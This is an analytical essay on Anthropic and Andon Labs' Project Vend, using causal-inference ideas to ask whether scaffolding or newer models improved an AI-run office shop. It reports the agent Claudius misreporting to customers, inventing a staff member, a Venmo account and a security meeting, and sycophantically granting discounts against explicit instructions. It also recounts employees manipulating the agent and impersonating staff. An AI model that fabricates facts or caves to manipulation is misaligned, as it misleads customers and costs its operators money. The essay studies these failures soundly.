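# Did better scaffolding fix the AI shopkeeper? Judging cause and effect in Project Vend's second phase and the later Vending-Bench tests

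## The AI-run shop, its first failures and the explanation offered for them

Project Vend is an experiment in which a language model runs a small shop. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which evaluates the safety of AI systems, began it in the spring of 2025 by putting Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop, a small refrigerator with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout, lost money. In *Project Vend* (2025), a post dated 27 June, Anthropic described what went wrong and said that many of the mistakes very likely happened because the model lacked adequate tools and instructions. If so, a developer with a disappointing agent should improve those first, though if the diagnosis is wrong, the effort may be better spent on the model itself.

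A shop was a practical choice because models are worth much more to an economy if they can work for days or weeks without a person stepping in, and a vending business is simple enough that failing at it would be informative. Andon Labs also made a simulated counterpart, *Vending-Bench* (2025), a test in which agents run a vending machine over a long period.

### Model, agent and scaffold

*What Is Claude?*, Gideon Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker article about Anthropic, describes a language model as an enormous pile of small numbers that converts words into numbers, computes with them and turns the results back into words. Training sets the numbers in the pile, which differ between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and its successors. On its own, a model cannot order soft drinks or keep a record from one day to the next of what it has ordered.

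Engineers turn a model into a shopkeeper by running it in a loop. The model receives a text describing the situation and writes a reply. If the reply requests a web search or a price change, ordinary software carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A model running in a loop like this, so that it can take actions over time, is called an agent. The scaffold is everything the engineers build around the model to make it an agent: the instructions, the tools, the memory, any procedures it must follow and any other agents it works with. Anthropic nicknamed its shopkeeping agent Claudius and kept the name when it later changed the underlying model.

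The spring 2025 stage, later called phase one, used a fairly plain scaffold. Claudius could search the web for products, change prices on the checkout system, and message its customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, on Slack. It also had a simulated email tool that could not send real emails. Claudius used it to ask Andon Labs for physical help, such as restocking, and to write to wholesalers. Andon Labs also played the wholesalers, without making this apparent to Claudius.

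Claudius received its instructions in a system prompt, which is text the model gets before any other input. According to the prompt, Claudius owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt also included rough limits on order sizes and Andon Labs' terms, which were an hourly fee for physical labour and no charge for answering questions. Claudius could sell things other than ordinary office snacks. The part of the prompt that Anthropic published has no rule about profit margins, discounts or checking an item's cost before quoting a price.

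Another tool let Claudius keep notes, for example on its current balance and projected cash flow. It needed notes because a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. A month of Slack messages, orders and search results exceeds that limit. Once a fact has dropped out of the window, the model can use it only by rereading a note or looking the fact up with a tool. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines that the firm had by then installed in various offices, reports that agents gave customers false information, for instance about the status of a special order, when the correct information no longer fitted in the window or when they failed to check a claim with a tool.

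### What went wrong in the first month

Claudius did some of the work well. It was good at finding suppliers, and when an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods. It took up a customer's suggestion to sell specialised items by pre-order and announced a "Custom Concierge" service. Employees tried from the start to make it misbehave, but it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

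An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. The joke caught on, and Claudius began taking orders for what it called "specialty metal items". Anthropic found that Claudius quoted prices for them without doing any research, so potentially high-margin goods sold for less than they had cost. Claudius had a working search tool throughout, so a missing tool does not explain the mispricing.

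Employees also persuaded Claudius over Slack to issue many discount codes, which other customers then used to get earlier quotes reduced. It gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. According to Lewis-Kraus, employees made up some of the codes, and one worker got a hundred per cent off.

One exchange about discounts bears most directly on causes. Claudius had been offering Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, and an employee asked whether this was wise when employees made up 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius replied that this was an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. There are at least two possible explanations. The decision may have dropped out of the context window without a useful note to preserve it, which would be a memory failure and therefore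 largely a fault of the scaffold. Or Claudius may still have had the decision in context but given in to the next customer who asked, which looks more like a fault of the model. Anthropic's account does not show which happened.

Claudius also missed chances to make money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when a six-pack sells online in the United States for $15. Claudius answered that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. It kept selling Coke Zero for $3.00 next to an employee refrigerator that had the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out.

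Claudius also hallucinated a payment account, meaning that it stated as fact something that had no basis. According to Anthropic, Claudius for a time told customers to pay into an account on the payment service Venmo that did not exist. Lewis-Kraus instead reports that Claudius itself made payments to the hallucinated account. Anthropic's version is probably the safer one because it ran the shop, but the disagreement shows how much of this history rests on anecdote.

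Anthropic published a chart of the shop's net value but did not give the figures in its text. In *An AI Ran a Vending Machine for a Month*, an article for the business magazine Inc., Ben Sherry writes that the value fell from roughly $1,000 to around $770 between 13 March and 17 April 2025. That is a loss of about 23 per cent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* describes a decline after Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes, then a brief recovery, then a sharp drop. Anthropic attributes the steepest drop to the purchase of cubes that Claudius then priced below what it had paid.

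Lewis-Kraus reports that selling tungsten cheaply cut the shop's net worth by 17 per cent on a single day in April. If the shop was worth between $770 and $1,000 beforehand, it lost between $130 and $170 that day, more than half of the whole month's loss. Accepting the Irn-Bru offer it refused would have recovered $85 before delivery and labour, over a third of that monthly loss. With sums this small, the bottom line is weak evidence about general competence. A single rule against selling below cost could have saved most of the money without fixing the other faults.

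### The identity episode

The strangest failure began on the afternoon of 31 March 2025, when Claudius hallucinated a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for other restocking services. Overnight it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs in person. According to Lewis-Kraus, it also claimed to have telephoned Andon's main office to complain. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of the firm, replied that it had hallucinated the call and that there was no main office.

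On the morning of 1 April, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, Claudius tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes recorded a meeting with security that never took place, at which it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

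Anthropic did not claim to know what set this off. It conceded that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive, since Claudius was told it was using email when it was really using Slack. It took the episode as a sign of how unpredictable models can be when they work through very long histories. It did not propose better tools as a fix, so the episode does not fit easily with its diagnosis of the other failures.

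### The June 2025 diagnosis and its rivals

Anthropic was much more confident about the ordinary business mistakes. It wrote that many of them were "very likely" the result of the model needing more scaffolding, meaning more careful prompts and easier-to-use business tools. It suggested better search tools, prompts that made Claudius reflect in a structured way on how the business was doing, and customer relationship management (CRM) software, which keeps a record of dealings with each customer. It reasoned that better tools and better ways of drawing out a model's abilities had brought rapid improvement in other domains. This analogy is a reasonable basis for a guess, but Anthropic did not support it with a run of the same shop in which only the scaffold changed. Anthropic added that Andon Labs had since improved the scaffold and made Claudius more reliable, but it gave no figures.

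Anthropic said that, besides scaffolding, general improvements in the models' intelligence and handling of long contexts could lead to a better shopkeeper. It also speculated that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant whatever customers asked for, including discounts.

The post oddly lists this suspicion among its examples of missing scaffolding. Anthropic thought stronger prompts could restrain the willingness, and perhaps they could. But the willingness itself would be a property of the model, and a model trained differently might never have needed the prompts. The post also uses "scaffolding" loosely elsewhere, when it explains improved scaffolding as additional tools and training, because training changes the model itself. If training counts as scaffolding, almost any improvement in Claudius would confirm the diagnosis, which would then hardly be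 worth testing.

Andon Labs put more weight on training in its August report. It wrote that all its agents were "very sycophantic" and that it was often obvious developers had trained the models to be helpful chatbots, not to run businesses. It listed giving discounts against explicit instructions as a common mistake, which is evidence against the idea that a firmer prompt would have been enough. But it also found that reminding an agent of its profit goal, and asking it to consider whether a plan was feasible, helped counter exploitative requests, so prompting did make a difference, at least when a person did it at the right moment.

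Other observers pointed to the customers. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' other founder, said that the real world was more complex than the simulation, but that the biggest reason the shop did worse was that human customers could talk to the agent. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Project Vend*, a short comment on his blog, that when he read about the set-up he first thought of gullibility, and wondered whether Anthropic's staff could resist tricking the machine. Evidently they could not, and many of them were adversarial customers, people who try to trick or pressure the agent instead of trading in good faith. Customers are part of neither the model nor the scaffold, so a shop can start doing better without a change to either, because its customers get bored of tricking it.

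Anthropic published the follow-up, *Project Vend: Phase two*, on 18 December 2025. The shop was doing considerably better, and the company again called a lack of scaffolding the likely reason for the shop's early struggles. Claudius now had new instructions, more tools and a manager agent, but Anthropic had also replaced Sonnet 3.7 with newer Claude models during the same months. The question is how much of the improvement came from the scaffold, and whether it helps explain why the first shop failed.

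## Stating the causal claim precisely enough to test it

In December 2025 Anthropic made two causal statements about its shop. The first was that Claudius had probably struggled in phase one because it lacked scaffolding. The second came after a short description of what was new in phase two, from the Claude models to the instructions and tools, when Anthropic wrote, "These changes did make Claudius's shop more successful." That credits all the changes together, including the newer models. Anthropic did not claim that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would have run a decent shop with the right tools, though a reader could easily infer this from the two statements combined. In June it had acknowledged that better models would help too.

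So there are three claims to keep apart:

1. The improvement claim: the new scaffold made the results of phase two better than they would otherwise have been.
2. The diagnosis: the lack of that scaffold caused the failures of phase one.
3. The sufficiency claim: the new scaffold would have been enough to make the shop succeed with the old model.

If a restaurant replaces both its cook and its oven and the dinners improve, the new oven may explain much of the improvement, because the new cook knows how to use it. That wouldn't show that the old oven ruined the earlier dinners, since the old cook might have burnt them in any oven.

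The claims also need a definition of success, because a scaffold could stop the AI from selling below cost without stopping it from imagining meetings with security staff. For simplicity, a shop succeeds here if it makes a profit over the period in question and fails if it loses money.

### Effects of causes and causes of effects

The improvement claim is about the effect of a change someone made. The diagnosis starts with an effect, the shop's losses, and looks for the cause. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, compare this kind of search to detective work, in which investigators look for a suspect whose habits fit the traces at the scene. They write that experiments cannot help with the search, because an experiment can only test a cause that somebody has already proposed.

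Epidemiologists and courts often face the detective's question, for instance when a patient dies after taking a drug. The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a measure for such cases, the probability of necessity (PN). Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, define it as follows:

PN = P(Y_{x′} = false | X = true, Y = true)

X is the suspected cause and Y the effect. Y_{x′} is the value Y would have had if X had been false, and the vertical bar means "given that". PN is the probability that the effect would not have happened without the cause, given that both did happen. In the diagnosis, X is "the shop lacks the new scaffold" and Y is "the shop loses money", so PN is the probability that the phase-one shop would have avoided its loss with the new scaffold but the same model, Sonnet 3.7.

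Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, P(Y_x = true | X = false, Y = false), which is the probability that adding the cause would produce the effect in a case that had neither. If the cause is the new scaffold and the effect is a profit, this is the chance that a shop with no new scaffold and no profit would have made a profit with the scaffold. Leaving aside shops that exactly break even, it equals the PN of the missing scaffold for the loss. The diagnosis and the sufficiency claim therefore coincide when the only question is whether one shop lost money in one period, which may be why people move from one to the other without noticing.

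They differ if "the failures" means particular mistakes, or if "enough" means enough in general. Showing Claudius what it had paid for each tungsten cube might well have prevented the loss on the cubes, but the shop could still have lost money on discounts. Tian and Pearl describe necessity as applying to a specific event and sufficiency as resting on a general tendency. A scaffold might have saved the shop that one spring without making Sonnet 3.7 a shopkeeper that usually turns a profit.

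An average effect can badly mislead about a single case, as Tian and Pearl show with an invented lawsuit over a patient's death. In a randomised trial, 1.6 per cent of patients given the drug died, against 1.4 per cent of those not given it. The drug looks nearly harmless, and a calculation from the trial alone would put the chance that it killed this patient at one in eight. But the court also has data on people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Half of them took it, and 0.2 per cent of the users died, against 2.8 per cent of the non-users. The non-users who died make up 1.4 per cent of the whole group, which is exactly the death rate the trial predicts if nobody takes the drug. Those deaths account for the whole predicted rate, so no user would have died without the drug and, sampling error aside, it certainly killed the patient.

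Even a good experiment usually leaves PN uncertain. Suppose Anthropic had run 200 shops on Sonnet 3.7 and given a random half of them the new scaffold, and that 80 of the 100 shops without it lost money, compared with 20 of the 100 with it. Tian and Pearl prove that in such a randomised comparison PN is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR, the relative risk, is the failure rate without the scaffold divided by the failure rate with it. Here RR is 4, so PN is at least 75 per cent. It could be as high as 100 per cent, because the scaffold might prevent every loss that would have happened without it and cause losses at 20 shops that would otherwise have been profitable. PN is exactly 75 per cent only if the scaffold never turns a profitable shop into a losing one. That assumption is doubtful for Project Vend, since Anthropic suspected that its manager agent may have been a hindrance.

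Tian and Pearl find that purely observational data, without added assumptions, allow PN to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) keeps Pearl's definitions and narrows the range by using partial knowledge of how the causes connect. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends PN to graded outcomes, such as a shop's takings, but the data again yield only a range unless one adds strong assumptions. We should therefore not expect one shop's history to give an exact probability for the diagnosis.

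### Four possible shops

Pairing an old or new model with an old or new scaffold gives four possible shops. Anthropic published results for two of them. The dollar figures here are invented.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | −$200 (phase one) | no published result |
| New model | no published result | +$400 (phase two) |

The real history was probably less tidy. Andon Labs had begun improving the scaffold by June 2025, so Claudius may have spent some time in the top right cell with a partly improved scaffold.

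The shop's result improves by $600 in the table, but two possible causes changed together, so the two known figures cannot show what produced the gain. This problem is called confounding. At least three very different scenarios fit both figures.

| World | Old model, new scaffold | New model, old scaffold | Scaffold effect (old model / new model) | Model effect (old scaffold / new scaffold) | Interaction |
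|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +$350 | −$150 | $550 / $550 | $50 / $50 | $0 |
| B | −$150 | +$350 | $50 / $50 | $550 / $550 | $0 |
| C | −$150 | −$150 | $50 / $550 | $50 / $550 | $500 |

Each effect is the difference between two neighbouring cells. In world A, the new scaffold adds $550 with either model, taking the old model from −$200 to +$350 and the new model from −$150 to +$400. The new model adds $50 with either scaffold. In world B these amounts are swapped, so the new model adds $550 and the new scaffold adds $50. In both worlds the two effects add up to $600, and it makes sense to say how much each change contributed.

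In world C, either upgrade alone gains $50, but the two together gain $600. The scaffold therefore adds $50 with the old model and $550 with the new one. The $500 difference is the interaction, which measures how much the effect of one change depends on whether the other has been made. For example, a shop might gain little from a tool for comparing suppliers if the old model forgets to use it, and little from a new model that would use the tool well but doesn't have it.

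Shadish and colleagues think most causes work in some such combination. A dropped match starts a forest fire only if the leaves are dry and there is oxygen, and a fire can also start without a match. They call such a cause an inus condition, the philosopher J. L. Mackie's term for an "insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition". One of their examples is Endostatin, a cancer drug that shrank tumours in Judah Folkman's Boston laboratory. Other researchers could not repeat the result, even with the drug from his laboratory, until they went there and learned how to store, handle and inject it. Anyone who tested the drug without knowing those details would have concluded that it did nothing.

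Testing the improvement claim requires the empty bottom left cell, the new model with the old scaffold, because phase two ran on a new model. The diagnosis and the sufficiency claim depend on the other empty cell, at top right, which is the old model with the new scaffold. In world A all three claims hold. In world B the scaffold improved phase two's result by only $50, and the old model would have lost money even with the new scaffold. World C is a problem for Anthropic's reasoning because the improvement claim is true there but the diagnosis is false of the shop's loss as a whole. The scaffold improved phase two's result by $550, yet Sonnet 3.7 with every new tool would still have lost $150, so the missing scaffold accounts for at most $50 of the original $200 loss.

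Suppose instead that both unobserved shops would have earned $350, so that either upgrade alone would have produced nearly all the improvement. Then the lack of scaffolding caused the phase-one loss, in the sense that the new scaffold would have prevented it. But the scaffold added only $50 to phase two, because the new model would have done almost as well without it. So even convincing evidence that the new tools help a new Claude model would not establish why the old one failed.

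In worlds A and B, we can say what percentage of the $600 gain came from the scaffold. In world C we can't, because the answer depends on which change the operators make first. If they install the scaffold first, it adds $50 and the model then adds $550. If they install the model first, it adds $50 and the scaffold then adds $550. A popular way to divide the gain in such cases is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, which averages each contributor's gain over every possible order. This gives the scaffold and the model ($50 + $550) / 2 = $300 each.

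This split treats the two changes alike, and the shares add up to the total, so it is a reasonable rule for dividing a bonus. But no operator in world C would see a $300 gain from either upgrade, whichever came first. The split is also $300 each in the world where either upgrade alone would have earned $350, even though the operator there should buy whichever is cheaper, while the operator in world C needs to buy both. One could instead report $50 for the scaffold, $50 for the model and a further $500 for combining them, which at least shows each effect separately.

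Interaction is therefore a different problem from confounding. Confounding is a gap in the evidence that results from the two missing shops would fill. In world C, there would still be no fact about how the $600 divides, even if we knew all four cells perfectly.

### What counts as a natural experiment

Sometimes the missing comparison arises without anyone planning it. *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* (de Vocht, Katikireddi and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case, cholera in Victorian London. One water company had moved its intake upstream on the Thames and another had not. Which company supplied a given house was close to random, and far fewer people died of cholera in the houses that got the upstream water. This was strong evidence that water carried the disease.

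Researchers disagree about what counts as a "natural experiment". Titiunik (2021), in *Natural Experiments*, distinguishes three uses of the term: random assignment by someone other than the researcher, assignment by an outside factor that loosely resembles a lottery, and any non-randomised comparison of treated and untreated groups. The political scientist Thad Dunning takes a strict view in *How plausible is as-if random?* (2012), a chapter of his book on the subject. He treats random or "as-if random" assignment as the defining feature and argues that, without a good case for it, a simple comparison of averages loses much of its credibility.

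Shadish and colleagues ask for a naturally occurring contrast between a treatment and a comparison condition. In their example, property values fall after an earthquake, and one can compare them with earlier values in the same place and with values in similar places that had no earthquake. The inference is strong because changes in property values do not cause earthquakes.

The UK Medical Research Council's 2012 guidance was broader. As de Vocht and colleagues summarise it, an event qualified if the researchers did not control it and it reached some people but not others, or some more than others. In *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025) present the latest revision, which keeps the broad definition. They object that "as-if random" is hard to define precisely and describes only one end of a spectrum.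 Scotland's minimum price for alcohol, which began in 2018, was not assigned at random, but it meets their definition because researchers could compare deaths and hospital admissions there with those in England, which had no such policy.

Under the broad definition, researchers must still find out how the exposed group came to be exposed. De Vocht and colleagues add two conditions for a convincing case: the outcome must not have caused the assignment, and the assignment must be independent of anything else that affects the outcome. For a test of Project Vend, a natural experiment is a change that nobody made for research but that still lets researchers compare outcomes with and without a cause, because who or what received it was unrelated to the outcome.

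### Project Vend against the definition

Project Vend fails the first requirement of even the lenient version. *Natural experiments in the built environment* (Bauman and Crane, 2026) describes natural experiments as studies in which researchers generally have no say in the design of the intervention. Anthropic and Andon Labs ran the Vend study and also chose which tools to add and when.

The shop's performance also influenced which changes were made. Anthropic says it rewrote the instructions in light of phase one and added the manager agent partly to stop the indiscriminate discounts and giveaways of the first month. So the outcome caused the assignment, which de Vocht and colleagues rule out.

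There was also no comparison shop. A second office where Sonnet 3.7 kept its plain scaffold through the autumn of 2025 would have shown how much results changed with time alone. Without one, we can only use the shop's own past to estimate what would have happened without the changes. Shadish and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this method with infants compared before and after a special diet. The infants are the same, but much besides their diet has changed. Claudius's customers changed too, as Anthropic mentions that they had begun to tire of pressing it for deals.

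Craig and colleagues include before-and-after studies without a control group among the methods for evaluating natural experiments, so the lack of a comparison shop would not by itself rule out a causal conclusion. But such a study works best when the change has a sharp date, so that one can see whether results shifted at that point. Anthropic concedes that there was no clean break between its phases and that it kept adjusting the set-up throughout.

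Regression to the mean could also explain some of the improvement. When luck contributes to a result, an unusually bad result tends to be followed by one closer to the average, even if nobody changes anything. Imagine a shop that has equal chances each month of losing $200 and of earning $100, an average loss of $50. If its owners intervene only after a $200 loss, the next month will on average be $150 better even if the intervention has no effect. Anthropic traces the steepest drop in the shop's value during phase one to a large purchase of metal cubes, a trend that began with one employee's joke. A month without such a joke would probably have looked better with the same model and tools.

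Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain most of the change. The effect is strongest when people pick out the worst of many results, but Anthropic had only one shop and would very likely have kept upgrading it even after a good first month. Regression also only pulls results towards the average, so if the old set-up lost money on average, luck alone would not produce a long run of profits. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared as phase two went on.

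The comparison is arguably still informative. It shows that some combination of model and scaffold can run this shop at a profit, which nobody could have inferred from phase one. A firm that intends to upgrade both at once needs to know only the combined gain, not how much each contributed. A big improvement is also harder to attribute to chance or mood than a small one. Still, Craig, Katikireddi and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Experiments*, advise researchers to consider alternative explanations even when an effect is large and quickly follows the change.

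Qualitative evidence is useful mainly because particular causes leave particular traces. If Claudius stopped selling below cost once a tool let it see its costs, and its messages show it checking them before it quoted a price, that is evidence for the tool's effect that the profit figure alone cannot provide. Craig and colleagues recommend this kind of evidence in their 2025 framework. They cite a study of a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados that used television archives and interviews to test whether public debate about the tax had itself changed what people bought. Slack messages could be used in the same way for a shop, though they would more readily show how a mistake stopped than what a different model would have done.

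Project Vend is an uncontrolled before-and-after comparison, meaning that it compares one combination of model, scaffold and customers with another and has no separate comparison group. It is not a natural experiment. In the vocabulary of Shadish and colleagues, it is closer to a quasi-experiment, a deliberate intervention without random assignment, but it lacks the control group and the series of earlier measurements that such studies use to rule out other explanations.

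## Listing everything that changed between the two phases

We can't credit any one change in phase two with the shop's improvement unless we know when it happened, because a tool that arrived after the shop had started earning money can't explain why it started. Anthropic marked four changes on its performance chart: the CRM software for customer records, a second machine in San Francisco, and new machines in New York and London. The text doesn't date them, and Anthropic concedes that "there is not a completely clean demarcation between phases".

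We can date most of the changes only to the period between 17 April 2025, when the published figures for the first month end, and 18 December, when Anthropic described the new set-up. Other sources narrow that period for some of them.

### Changes to the model and the scaffold

Claudius first ran on Sonnet 3.7, then on Sonnet 4.0 (usually called Sonnet 4), and later on Sonnet 4.5. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview with Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson recalls the first version running on Sonnet 3.5. Both of Anthropic's posts give 3.7, so he probably misremembered.

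Sonnet 4 was running some of Andon Labs' shops by 28 August, the date of the firm's safety report. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September and claimed significant advances in autonomous work (Nolan, 2025, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5*), which running a shop requires. Anthropic could have tried the model in the shop before releasing it, so even the release date is only a guide.

The manager agent, Seymour Cash, is easier to date. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations* (2025), a podcast episode of 16 August, Petersson describes a vote that Claudius was organising. A customer claimed that all 164,000 Apple employees backed his choice, and Claudius added 164,000 votes. Petersson didn't explain what the vote was for, but when he told the story again to Latent Space, it was the vote on the new manager's name. So the manager was at least planned by mid-August. One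 of its messages also sets a "Q3 Mission" of $15,000 in revenue, which points to July, August or September if the agent was using calendar quarters.

Anthropic lists several new tools besides the CRM software. Claudius got an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item, and a web browser for checking prices and comparing suppliers. It could also create payment links to collect money before ordering, set itself reminders, and make feedback forms. Its new instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a product request.

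Andon Labs' founders mention changes that are missing from Anthropic's list. In phase one, a single agent had to jump between all the Slack conversations. Axel Backlund told Latent Space that phase two began by splitting the work among parallel branches of the same agent. Each branch had a context suited to its own conversation, and the branches shared some memory, so customers still seemed to be talking to one Claudius. This change could matter a good deal if crowded, very long histories caused some of the early mistakes. The Cognitive Revolution also mentions a memory of individual customers, which may overlap with the CRM software.

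Andon Labs also describes using a scheduled message to prompt its agents every day to reflect on their goals and actions. The firm used it to look for signs of misbehaviour, but it resembles the structured reflection that Anthropic had recommended in June to improve the running of the business. Another fix addressed impersonation. The agents once saw only the names of Slack users, so some customers copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody placed the order, because a person still had to approve the purchase.

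The table gives the full record. "In the window" means a change happened between 17 April and 18 December 2025, and the written sources give no more exact date.

| Change | When | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 | In the window; in use at some Andon Labs machines by 28 August | Model |
| Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | Public release on 29 September; in the shop by 18 December | Model |
| New instructions, including required checks | In the window, with repeated revisions | Scaffold |
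| CRM software | In the window | Scaffold |
| Purchase costs always visible | In the window | Scaffold |
| Web browser and deeper supplier research | In the window | Scaffold |
| Payment links, reminders and feedback forms | In the window | Scaffold |
| Parallel branches with some shared memory | Start of phase two | Scaffold |
| Memory of individual customers | By 16 August | Scaffold |
| Daily message prompting reflection | By 28 August at Andon Labs' machines | Scaffold |
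| Manager agent, Seymour Cash | Vote on its name by 16 August | Scaffold |
| Merchandise agent, Clothius | In the window, after the manager | Scaffold and business |
| Second San Francisco machine | In the window | Business |
| New York and London machines | By November | Business |
| In-house laser etcher | In the window | Business |
| Staff tire of pressing for deals | Still several attempts a day in August; fewer by December | Customers |

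### Changes to the business and its customers

The four possible shops in the previous section differed only in model and scaffold. The real shop also went through at least two other kinds of change, and either could raise profits even if Claudius became no better at its job.

Clothius is hard to classify because it is part of the scaffold, as a second shopkeeping agent with its own design tools, but it also brought in a new line of products. Anthropic's staff were asking for a lot of merchandise, and Clothius made T-shirts, hats and a branded stress ball, which became its most popular custom product. Based on Anthropic's product chart, The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* puts the profit margin on the stress ball at over 40 per cent and the loss on the hats at 50 per cent. A shop that adds a popular, high-margin product will probably earn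 more even with the same shopkeeper, though the agents deserve some credit for the design, pricing and ordering of the stress balls.

Even for a single product, the causes are hard to separate. Tungsten cubes caused the steepest loss in phase one, but Clothius later made a profit on some types. Anthropic says this became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave logos itself. By then the agents also had visible purchase costs, required price checks and a newer model. Any of these changes might have turned the loss into a profit, including the etching machine, which is part of neither the model nor the scaffolding.

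The customers also changed. In August, Andon Labs was seeing several attempts a day to fool its agents at most of its deployments. By December, Anthropic had noticed that its employees were making fewer such attempts, and it gave Claudius to Wall Street Journal reporters for fresh testing. The company said employees had tired of pressing for deals largely because they had moved on to other tricks. Talking Claudius into a discount costs the shop money, but getting it to end every message with a particular emoji does not, so the shop could have become more profitable without becoming much harder to fool.

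The new offices in New York and London may have had the opposite effect, because the novelty had presumably not worn off for customers there. Any boredom among customers in San Francisco would therefore have helped only part of the business.

### What stayed the same

Anthropic did not train a model specially for shopkeeping. It also didn't add sophisticated new guardrails or classifiers (separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs) to protect Claudius against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Special training and new protections of this kind therefore can't explain the improvement. However, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 came out of new rounds of general training, which may have made them better shopkeepers without anyone intending it.

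Claudius also still could not make payments, because Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that Claudius would always check with a person before buying anything. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that Andon Labs was lenient about approvals, but would not let a badly jailbroken agent spend, say, $6,000 on a ten-inch titanium cube. Such a check limits the worst losses whatever model or tools the agent uses.

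### The published results

Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin were "largely eliminated" as phase two progressed. It is more cautious about the cause in a chart caption, writing that the changes to the set-up "seem to have stabilized and, eventually, improved" the business. Elsewhere in the post, it jokes that the shop was expanding abroad when it could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

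The weekly chart runs from March to December 2025. According to The Decoder, the shops had sharp losses in April and May and made a profit every week from October onwards. The May losses make it a little harder to divide the chart neatly into phases, because they came after the month that Anthropic wrote up as phase one.

The shop could also have made money every week in October and November without recovering its losses from the spring. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, told CBS News that Claudius had "lost quite a bit of money" and kept getting scammed (*Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*). One of his staff had got $200 out of it by claiming that it had already promised a discount. Rogelberg (2025), in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*, dates the interview to November 2025. Graham may have been speaking before the profitable weeks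 began, or he may have meant the total since March.

The weekly figures combine all the sites. Three or four shops can earn more than one shop even if none of them improves, and pooling also hides bad weeks. Suppose a machine has a 20 per cent chance of losing $100 in any week and otherwise makes $110. Four such machines, if their bad weeks are independent, lose money as a group in fewer than 3 per cent of weeks, because the group is still $20 ahead when two of them do badly. The chart would show almost no losing weeks, even though each machine was performing as before.

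Project Vend's machines shared models and much of their scaffold, so a common fault could hit all of them in the same week. Combining their profits would then hide less than if the machines were independent. Separate figures for the original San Francisco shop would show how much the expansion contributed, but Anthropic published only the combined profits.

The cost of human labour is also unclear. In December Anthropic wrote that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support". People stocked the shelves, delivered orders and rescued the agents from awkward situations with customers. Anthropic does not say whether the profits in its charts were calculated after paying Andon Labs' hourly fee for physical work, or whether anyone charged for the rescues. In a hypothetical case, a shop that earns $200 a week with eight hours of unpaid help would make nothing if it had to pay $25 an hour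 for that help.

Whether the amount of help changed matters even more for judging cause and effect. If staff stepped in more often in phase two, they may have caused some of the gain, and if they stepped in less, the agents improved by more than the profits suggest. Anthropic doesn't report how often staff intervened in either phase. It also doesn't estimate how much the weekly results would vary by chance, though a single big order could change them considerably in a business this small.

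### A midpoint in August 2025

Andon Labs' safety report describes the agents partway through these changes. The firm had seven vending machines at several AI companies and companies close to the field. By 28 August it had used six models, and the machines had made more than $14,000 in sales to more than 500 users. One deployment already had a chief executive agent over two others, and the three had been working together "for months". Yet Andon Labs found that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened.

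Its worst example is a "Happy Hour" run by an agent on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent was selling everything for $1, including special orders, and agreed to sell one customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. When another customer found nothing he wanted in stock, the agent suggested he buy $50 of store credit for $1.

A third customer, whom Andon Labs calls Ben, asked for a thousand of these credits for $1,000. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. When Ben asked it to do the maths correctly, it apologised, called the deal an incredible investment and offered him $50,000 of credit. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. After a further $13 of orders, Ben had $48,987 of credit left and had in effect paid nothing. Andon Labs puts the direct loss at $49,000.

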